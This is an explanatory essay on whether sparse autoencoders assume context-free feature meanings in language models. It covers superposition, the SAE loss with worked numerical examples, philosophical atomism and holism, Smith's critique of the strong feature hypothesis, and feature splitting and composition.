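# Does sparse dictionary learning wrongly assume that network features carry context-free meanings?

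## Sparse autoencoders and three views of where meaning comes from

Sparse dictionary learning is a method for describing what happens inside a neural network. It rewrites the numbers that a network computes partway through its work as a sum of a few parts from a long learned list. Researchers mostly do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, and mostly apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain in human terms how such networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers usually give each part a short English label, which seems to imply that the part has the same meaning wherever it appears. Critics doubt that anything inside a network has a meaning of that kind.

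In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with about 34 million entries, or latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. One latent, now a well-known example, responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and to images of the bridge, although the SAE had learned only from text. When the researchers set the latent to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

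For the label "Golden Gate Bridge" to hold in every text, the latent would have to respond whenever the bridge comes up, and only then. What it adds to the sum would have to stand for the bridge in both a travel guide and an engineering report, and turning it up would have to push the model's output the same way in both. On the most demanding reading, it would also have to mean the bridge whatever the other 34 million latents meant. The published evidence complicates the first condition. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest responses were nearly all to the bridge itself, while weaker ones were also to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the paper, objects that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time when the latent is active.

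### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes the list through a series of layers that change it. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. A list of three numbers gives a point in ordinary space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Researchers treat longer lists the same way, so they speak of "directions" in a space with thousands of dimensions.

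Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention stage, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream, an idea that the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, traces to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Layers use it as a shared channel. *Talking Heads* found that in two language models, layers write features into small regions of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there.

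A token therefore starts with the same list wherever it occurs, and the layers then change that list according to the surrounding text. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) imagines the word "lion" in a sentence about a toy lion, where the layers might remove something like *ferocious* and add something like *cuddly*. Everyone agrees that a word's activation depends on context in this way, but there is disagreement about the parts into which an SAE divides the activation, and whether *cuddly* is the same part in every sentence that contains it.

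### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Individual neurons, each a single number in the list, rarely work as such parts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. There is even less reason to single out one number in the residual stream. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could scramble the axes of this type of representation, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically with entirely different coordinates.

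The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A mixed colour is the sum of its arrows, each scaled by the amount of that colour. Different mixtures can land on the same point. A dark red made of one third red has the same position as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because the green and blue arrows together cancel two thirds of the red. If every colour may use at most two of the three arrows, each point stands for only one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented because they need all three.

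Sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once, plays the same role in a network. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Since the angles are not exactly right angles, the presence of one feature makes others look slightly present too, which is called interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition,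 while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

Some neurons are polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. The team also found polysemantic neurons in models it had trained to avoid superposition.

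### The linear representation hypothesis

Superposition presupposes that features are directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions that add up to the activation. If two features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, they contribute $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the phrase in machine learning; psychologists had used it earlier for unrelated ideas, such as a mental number line.

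Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into two properties. The first is linearity, as just described. The second is decomposability, which means that activations break down into features "the meaning of which is not dependent on the value of other features". A representation could in principle have either property without the other.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) took an image-recognition network's activation for a pink ball, subtracted the activation for a ball, and added the activation for an elephant. The result came close to the activation for a pink elephant. They conclude that the network has a context-independent direction for "pink", though they limit the demonstration to this local example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates a modest version of the linear representation hypothesis, that a direction can represent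 a concept effectively, from a strong version, that directions represent all concepts best. It treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The strong feature hypothesis is the more ambitious claim that single-meaning directions are enough to express all of a network's workings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to recover the list. An SAE attempts this with two steps of arithmetic. The encoder decides how strongly each latent fires on an activation $x$:

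$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of weights, and the product $w_i \cdot x$ measures how well the activation matches them. The bias $b_i$ shifts the score up or down, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. A latent fires when its result is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions $d_i$, each scaled by how strongly its latent fired, plus a constant $b$:

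$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount for each latent in proportion to how strongly it fires. This amount is multiplied by $\|d_i\|$, the length of the latent's direction, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making latents fire weakly and lengthening their directions to compensate. Grindrod explains that without a restriction such as the sparsity penalty, the SAE could simply copy its input. *Follow the Features* (2026) still describes this penalty, known as L1, as a common choice.

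In a small invented example, the activation is $x = (2, 2, 1)$ and the dictionary has five latents, each with a direction of length one. Each latent's encoder weights equal its direction, every encoder bias is −0.5, and the constant $b$ is zero.

| Latent | Direction | Match with $x$ | After the bias | Fires at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
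| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0 |

Two latents fire, so the reconstruction is 2.3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.38, 1.84, 0.5), which misses the true activation by 0.62, 0.16 and 0.5. The squared errors sum to 0.66. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8, so the loss is 0.66 + 2.8 = 3.46.

Latents 1, 2 and 3 would reconstruct (2, 2, 1) exactly if they fired at their full matches of 2.8, 0.4 and 1.0. But the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 4.2, so minimizing the loss selects the two-latent description. If λ is 0.1, the three-latent description is selected instead, because it has a loss of 0.42 and the two-latent one has a loss of 0.94. The number of parts this activation "has" therefore depends here on the researcher's choice of λ.

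The penalty is also why latent 1 fires at 2.3 when its match is 2.8. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists this shrinkage as a known side effect of L1 and describes alternatives. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents for each input, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a latent does not fire.

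An SAE's dictionary size is its number of latents, five in the example, and its L0 is the average number that fire per token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. Templeton and colleagues went up to 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300, or less than one in 100,000, fired on an average token. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent may be unexplained. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

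Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes features that tend to occur together, because mixing them improves the reconstruction. An L0 that is too high also mixes features. They judge that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

### Labels, latents and features

The loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction and contains no term for meaning. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the recovery of any particular underlying structure as a separate question that needs its own test. People, or other language models, assign meanings to the features afterwards.

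Researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the model and the SAE and collecting the passages on which a latent fires, sorted by strength. A language model then writes a description of the latent based on these passages, and may also use the next tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. To check the description, researchers can have a model use it alone to predict how strongly the latent will fire on new passages. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about 1,000 activations of the bridge latent from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it). The strong activations all scored well. This tests whether the text is about the bridge when the latent fires. The team found it harder to test whether the latent fires whenever the text is about the bridge, because it is hard to gather an unbiased set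 of texts about a concept. The Wikipedia sentences were a basic check of this.

Grindrod describes four latents from the SAE of Bricken and colleagues that fire noticeably on "growing" in an opening line of *Moby-Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". One covers forms of "grow", and another covers words ending in "-ing". A person labelled the third, with a question mark, as words predicting "me", "myself" or "I", and its automatic label also includes actions and the passage of time. The fourth has an automatic label about physical actions involving force, but its strongest examples looked to Grindrod more like verbs about body parts, as in knees flexing or nostrils flaring, which would fit Melville's sentence better.

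Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis. They consider selected activating passages alone to be weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence comes from testing the label against texts that closely resemble the target but lack the property, and from showing that the label fits similar latents less well.

Latents and features are therefore different things. A latent is a component of the SAE, an encoder with a decoder direction, and it certainly exists. A feature is a property that the network itself represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines features as interpretable properties of the input that the model computes. Many papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake "the SAE has a bridge latent" for "Claude has a bridge feature".

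The notion of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues weigh three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. They use the third, which they admit is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

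### Atomism, decomposition and holism

Philosophers have long disagreed about where a word's meaning comes from, and the same disagreement applies to latents. The word "bachelor" illustrates the main positions.

Semantic atomism is the view that a unit has its meaning whether or not any other unit has one. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* describes atomists as explaining meaning without referring to other sentences and beliefs. On one version, "bachelor" means what it does because of a causal link between the word and actual bachelors. Someone could then mean *bachelor* by the word without having words for marriage, men or weddings.

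The decompositional view holds that complex meanings are built from a stock of basic ones. In the textbook example, "bachelor" might encode *adult unmarried male* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Word Meaning*). Grindrod traces the approach to the philosophers Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor in 1963, and notes that each word is usually understood to draw on only some of the basic meanings, so *man* is part of the meaning of "bachelor" but not of "breakfast". Applied to a language model, the view treats SAE latents as the basic meanings and lets each contribute by degree. The view leaves open whether the basic meanings are atomistic.

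Semantic holism holds that a unit's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes a strict form, in which a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest. "Bachelor" is tied to "husband", "husband" to "wedding", "wedding" to "church", and so on, so a change in the meaning of "church" would slightly change the meaning of "bachelor". A more limited position, molecularism, ties "bachelor" only to a small group of words, such as "man" and "married". In a language model, the relations in holism could be distances between activations. "Bachelor" would then get its meaning from being near some words and far from others, and no direction would have a meaning by itself.

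## What the method assumes about features

The training loss has no term for meaning, so a researcher can train an SAE without committing to atomism, decomposition or holism. But the method does make assumptions about the structure of the network's activations. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) lists four: the network computes features from its input, each feature has a single direction, the network adds these directions together, and only a few features are present at a time. All four could be true of features that no person would understand.

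### What the equations fix

The decoder adds together latent directions that stay fixed after training, whatever text the model reads. In the five-latent example, latent 3 adds (0, 0, 0.5) to the reconstruction when it fires at 0.5, whether or not latent 1 is firing. If a larger SAE had latents for *toy* and *lion*, the *toy* latent could not change what the *lion* latent adds. The SAE could only offset part of the *lion* latent's contribution by adding another direction, or use a separate latent for toy lions.

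The encoder's assumptions differ between types of SAE. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent fires on every activation on one side of a flat boundary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept's activations from all others. TopK SAEs can isolate concepts that lie at different angles from the origin, but they use the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts take up more dimensions than others. In experiments on synthetic data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. If a concept is missing from a dictionary, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

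Whether a latent fires may also depend on the other latents' scores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that this is the case in a TopK SAE, whereas latents in a ReLU SAE fire independently. Latent 3 in the example scores 0.5 on the activations (2, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1), so it fires on both. If the SAE kept only the highest-scoring latent, latent 3 would still fire on (0, 0, 1) but not on (2, 2, 1), where latent 1 scores 2.3.

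The latents an SAE learns also depend on what varies separately in the training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. The sparsity penalty can even favour merging them. Suppose two features always appear at the same strength $s$, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Two latents would reconstruct them perfectly, with firing strengths that add up to $2s$. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions would reconstruct them equally well while firing at about $1.41s$, so its penalty would be lower. This holds even if the two features are unrelated in meaning.

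A good reconstruction does not show that latents are parts of an activation's meaning. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many of the columns would be identical, and one could recombine them to make many different words, but one could not learn from them what the words mean. Grindrod grants that people can often interpret latents, unlike the columns.

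There is also some evidence that adding latents together differs from combining meanings. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines the set of latents active at once. If each latent contributed its own meaning to the whole, a change in a text's meaning should bring a matching change in the set. The changes matched for synthetic inputs in a toy model, but in natural text, changes in the set did not match the changes in meaning that people perceive. The paper presents its evidence as preliminary.

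A latent gets its meaning when someone labels it. Zhang and colleagues write that a direction by itself does not specify a concept. In practice, the concept is specified by the set of inputs that activate the latent. A latent that fires on tigers and cars has a definite set of inputs, but it seems to have two meanings because English has no word for "tiger or car". Whether a latent has one meaning therefore depends partly on the vocabulary of the person labelling it.

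### Four senses of "context-free"

Critics who call latents context-free and researchers who defend them can mean different things by "context-free". The four conditions already described for the Golden Gate Bridge latent correspond to four senses of the term, and the assumption behind each sense has a different source.

| Sense | What it would mean for the bridge latent | Where the assumption comes from |
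|---|---|---|
| Same trigger | It fires whenever a text concerns the bridge, and only then | The label |
| Same direction | It adds the same direction every time it fires | The equations |
| Same effect | Turning it up changes the model's output in the same way in every text | The label, when researchers use it to predict or steer behaviour |
| Independent meaning | It would mean the bridge whatever other features the model had | Neither |

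The encoder applies the same weights to every activation, so the equations do fix which activations make a latent fire. Labelling the latent adds a claim about which texts produce those activations. Bricken and colleagues tested one such claim for a latent that they had labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fired. The label was very reliable when the latent fired strongly (98 per cent of those tokens were Arabic script) but poor when it barely fired (25 per cent). The latent also missed some Arabic, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fired.

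An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what later layers do with them, so training does not account for a latent's effect. Bricken and colleagues treat agreement between a latent's effect and its trigger as one mark of a useful decomposition, and they checked for it separately. When they removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. Their model had only one layer, though, so a latent's effect on the output scores was roughly proportional to how strongly it fired. In a deeper model, later layers can respond to the same added direction in different ways. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* makes a related distinction between forming a representation and using it. A researcher may be able to read a feature off the activations even if the network never uses it to produce its output.

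The fourth sense, atomism, is easy to confuse with the decomposability that Elhage and colleagues describe, but it is stronger. Decomposability would require the bridge latent to mean the bridge whether or not a *toy* latent is also firing. Atomism would require it to mean the bridge even in a model with no features for cities, roads or water. A chess bishop is independent in the first way but not the second. It moves diagonally wherever the other pieces stand, but it is a bishop only because of rules that also define the other pieces.

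Training an SAE does not assume that each latent has its meaning independently of the others, because the loss would be the same whatever gave latents their meaning. Labelling latents does not assume this either, since the label "Golden Gate Bridge" could correctly predict when a latent fires even if that latent had its meaning only through its relations to thousands of others. Grindrod still thinks that a flat list of labelled directions suggests atomism, the view that meanings are independent in this way. This is a claim about the picture of meaning that the method encourages.

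### Why fixed directions allow for context

A word's meaning depends on the sentence it is in, and a method with a fixed dictionary can take this into account. The encoder reads activations rather than words, and the attention layers have already adjusted those activations to the surrounding text. A latent can therefore be as specific to a context as the activations allow.

Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds most strongly to "the" in mathematical prose. They call such latents token-in-context features and were struck by how many they found. In one of their larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

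An invented example shows how a latent with fixed weights can respond to context. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 when the token is "the", and attention sets the second to 1 when the surrounding text is mathematical. A latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1.5. The activation is (1, 0) for "the" in a novel and (0, 1) for "lemma" in a proof. In both cases the latent's score is −0.5, so it does not fire. For "the" in a proof, the activation is (1, 1), the score is 0.5, and the latent fires. The latent's decoder direction is fixed, but whether it fires on "the" depends on context.

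The method therefore assumes that directions are stable, but not that word meanings are. The word "lion" can activate different latents in a sentence about a toy and in one about a safari, and a holist about word meaning could accept this.

However, this reply does not show that the labels are correct. The label "'the' in mathematical prose" still implies one trigger across all mathematical prose, and the latent does not quite fit that description. It predicts the rest of a noun phrase, making words such as "denominator" more likely, and it also fires on "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows. Someone who looked only at its effect on predictions might label it "a mathematical noun is coming". Bricken and colleagues also suggest that one might describe token-in-context latents more simply as a family with two dimensions, one for the token and one for the context. "'The' in mathematical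 prose" would then be a combination of a token and a context, even though the dictionary lists it as a single feature.

An SAE's objective also ignores how a token's activation relates to those of the tokens before it. The loss scores each token's activation separately and averages the results, so shuffling these activations in the training data would not change it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this amounts to assuming that the latents active on one token are independent of those active on the next, and that the number of latents needed stays constant over the course of a text. Neither assumption held in the two language models they examined. The activations for the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation, and activations took up more dimensions as a text went on.

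An SAE can still learn a latent that stays on throughout a passage, since the loss does not penalize this, but the loss does not reward it either. Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative that first predicts as much of each activation as it can from the preceding text, then looks for sparse parts in what remains. Their criticism concerns relations between activations at different points in a text, so it would apply even if each latent's trigger never changed.

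### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that much work on SAEs implicitly relies on more than the linear representation hypothesis. Smith distinguishes a weak form of that hypothesis, in which networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all features this way. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong form with a further assumption, monosemanticity, which holds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe the whole model.

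Linearity does not guarantee monosemanticity. A program that repeats a step keeps count of how many times it has done so, and a network might keep a similar count along a single direction. The direction would have a definite function, but a person who looked only at the texts that activate it might never work out what that function was. In the comments on the post, Smith adds that a network could also have features that people understand but store them in some format other than directions.

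Small networks provide a counterexample to the strong form of the linear hypothesis, which holds that all networks represent everything as directions. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks marked each item's position by the scale at which they stored it. The positions form layers like those of an onion, and any single direction cuts through several layers. Larger networks gave each position its own region of the space, which fits the linear hypothesis better. The study is little evidence of how common such exceptions are in large language models, although those models also seem to represent some things, such as the days of the week, in more than one dimension.

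The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that a defender can always say a counterexample was not one of the "some" features. It proposes that each claim specify a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of data. The choice of feature can decide the result, as it did for a language model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Simple linear classifiers trained on its activations could tell black pieces from white only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead trained classifiers to tell which pieces belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not thought of at first.

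Smith's main objection to the method is that researchers often judge a latent by the texts that activate it most, which presumes monosemanticity as well as linearity. In some small models, Smith found latents that helped the model track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated these latents most across the whole dataset suggested much narrower roles. Smith concludes that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, an idea adapted from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. A less radical explanation is that the strongest examples are a poor sample of what a broad latent does. Either way, labels based on those examples alone would have missed the latents' grammatical role.

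One commenter doubted that existing techniques could distinguish between the strong linear hypothesis being false and its being true of features that people cannot interpret. The commenter had helped test steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Many concepts had not steered well, which the commenter took as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. Smith replied that finding a mechanism with a clear function that did not break down into directions would count against the hypothesis. Another commenter asked whether the MLPs in every transformer were already such mechanisms. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but noted that *Toy Models of Superposition* had raised the possibility of explaining MLPs as approximate operations on directions, with the rest being noise.

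A third commenter gave a reason to expect directions in at least some places. If a layer has to make a yes-or-no decision, there is a boundary between the two answers, and a direction at right angles to it. Smith thought the question was empirical, and that the many examples researchers had found were better evidence than any theoretical argument.

### Explicit and tacit representation

Even if every direction in a network had one clear meaning, a list of them might leave out much of what the network represents. Smith takes this argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price, and tacitly if it behaves in the right way without such a part.

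Smith uses chess as an example. A player probably has some inner representation of the board, but this does not explain how the player chooses a move, since the player would still have to choose one on the inner board. At some point the player must simply be able to choose a move. A player can also know how a knight moves without storing a rule, by having habits that produce legal knight moves.

The chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A. We may be able to read some judgements about a position's strength from the network, and something in the program must record that it chose A. But the reason for the choice lies in the search as a whole, and there may be no part that represents it.

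A commenter asked whether a mathematical measure of how hard a task is to learn could capture this distinction. Smith thought not, because the same task can have both kinds of solution. For example, a program could rank chess moves either by applying an explicit rule to the board or by searching.

The argument is about whether a dictionary can be complete, and it doesn't settle whether the entries are context-free. Smith criticizes a proposal to make models safe by listing all their features and checking for dangerous ones. The proposal would fail if a model could pursue a goal without having a feature for it, just as bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce without representing reproduction. AlphaZero shows only that this is possible, because ordinary code carries out its search. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

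### The regress objection

The chess argument also suggests a problem with using features to explain understanding. If a model recognizes Arabic "with an Arabic feature", one still has to explain how the feature recognizes Arabic. It might respond to Arabic characters or to grammar, which would be very different abilities with the same label.

In a later review of the post, Smith puts the objection more generally. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept, and citing another feature only raises the same question again. Smith compares this to the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining how a person sees by imagining a smaller person watching inside the head. Smith thinks the objection is probably fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity, and says that the post should have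 been more confident and that a better title would have said the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. Smith finds it more defensible to treat directions as a network's main internal format without assuming that people can interpret them, but is sceptical of that too. On this view, SAEs are still useful for exploration, as approximations.

The objection is strong against the claim that finding the Arabic latent explains how the model understands Arabic, but much weaker against the claim that the latent means Arabic. The height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature without the mercury understanding anything, and an atomist can say that a reliable causal link gives a latent its meaning in the same way, without any further feature. Smith, however, holds that representations get their meaning from what the network does with them. If so, a latent's meaning would depend on the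 layers that use it, even if its direction were exactly the same in every text.

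## Feature splitting and whether larger dictionaries reach the smallest units

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size before they train it. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, several narrower latents often replaced a single broader one, which they called feature splitting. If latents matched a fixed stock of features in the network, enlarging the dictionary would only add missing features until it contained them all.

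One example is base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. One of the three fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third made no obvious sense until the team noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The strings that activated it most encoded ordinary text, unlike those for the other two. The team had not expected the model to make this distinction.

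If the first base64 latent had been an atom, it should not have split in a larger dictionary, and the same applies to the three that replaced it. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that this splitting has an end. They suggested that training an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarize. The network would store similar true features in similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, features for full stops in different contexts might all predict a space and a capital letter. On this account, a larger dictionary has a higher resolution. However, the team also found that latents in one dictionary could both split and merge to form those in the next larger one, and merging is harder to explain as a gain in resolution.

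Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, proposed a different explanation. Suppose the network has one feature for the word "the", one for mathematical prose and one for topology. A small dictionary might have a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, and a larger one might have a latent for "the" in mathematical prose about topology. The second latent is more specific because it combines more features, so it is further from being an atom. Both explanations predict that split latents will point in similar directions, the earlier one because the network packs similar features together and Till's because the latents share a part. The similarity that Bricken and colleagues observed is therefore not evidence for one over the other.

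### Why a "blue square" latent lowers the penalty

Leask and colleagues illustrate an explanation like Till's with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Every input is one coloured shape. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

To calculate the losses, suppose that the six features have perpendicular directions of length one, each feature has strength 1 when present, and the decoder's constant is zero. The activation for a blue square is then the *blue* direction plus the *square* direction. By Pythagoras, its length is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. A "blue square" latent, whose direction also has length one, must therefore fire at about 1.41 to reproduce it.

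| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Firing strengths | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The reduction in the penalty is like the distance saved by cutting diagonally across a square field instead of walking along two sides. It is the same for all nine inputs, so the larger dictionary has the lower loss at any λ for which its latents fire at all. Allowing for shrinkage changes the losses but not which dictionary has the lower one. A method that directly limits the number of active latents favors combinations even more, since a combination needs one latent instead of two.

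The penalty can also merge two features that always occur together, but here blue and square are independent, and only a third of blue things are square. Merging them still lowers the loss because the larger dictionary has room for every combination. With only six "coloured shape" latents, three of the nine inputs would have no latent, and if λ is small, the resulting errors would raise the loss by more than the reduced penalty lowered it. With ten colours and ten shapes, the parts would need 20 latents and the combinations 100. The loss penalises active latents but not dictionary size, so it favours combinations more as dictionaries grow.

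Leask and colleagues call this feature composition. The same change can be both composition and splitting. In the larger dictionary, "blue" has split into "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", while "blue" and "square" have merged into "blue square". This would explain the complicated pattern of splits and merges that Bricken and colleagues found.

Composition can also leave rare features without a latent. Till imagines a dictionary with three latents for a network with three features, two common and one rare. The SAE might use its latents for the first common feature alone, the second alone, and the two together. It would then have no latent for the rare feature, and someone reading the labels would not know that anything was missing.

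### Whether splitting comes to an end

The field-crossing argument applies to any activation on which two latents pointing in different directions fire, because a third latent pointing straight at the activation would reproduce it equally well with a lower sparsity penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this argument to dictionaries of unlimited size. An optimal solution then has one latent for every activation in the data, although activations that lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant can share one. An ideal set of latents would therefore exist, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, but it would be closer to an index of the training data than to a list of features.

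Dorrell's proof concerns the best possible solution to the L1 loss, and it lets each latent fire at whatever strength is best for each activation. An SAE's encoder has to compute firing strengths with a single layer of weights, so a real SAE may fall well short of that solution.

Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that fires only when another latent does, unless their directions are identical. For example, it cannot contain a "labrador" latent that fires only alongside a "dog" latent. It must instead have latents that never fire together, such as one for labradors and one for other dogs. A missing "dog" latent therefore does not show that the network lacks a general representation of dogs. Dorrell tested the underlying condition on about 3,700 frequently active latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and found no pair that violated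 it.

### Experiments with known parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. Small artificial networks are useful because researchers can choose the features themselves and check whether an SAE recovers them.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained SAEs on toy models that stored two colours and two shapes in two dimensions. When every input had one colour and one shape, the SAEs mostly learned colour-shape pairs. This held across a hundredfold range of both λ and the learning rate. The SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly when the strengths of colour and shape varied independently. Two colours and two shapes make four pairs, so the SAEs needed no more dictionary entries to learn the pairs than to learn the four individual features.

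The team then made the parts easier to find by showing a colour or a shape alone in 75 per cent of the inputs. More SAEs found the parts, but many still did not. The penalty cannot fully explain this, because it is lower for the parts than for the pairs. If all strengths are 1, a dictionary of the four parts has an average penalty of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25, while a dictionary of the four pairs has a penalty of 1.41 on every input. Some of the SAEs therefore seem to have settled on a solution that was poor even as measured by their own loss. Till had noticed the same problem in the team's first experiment.

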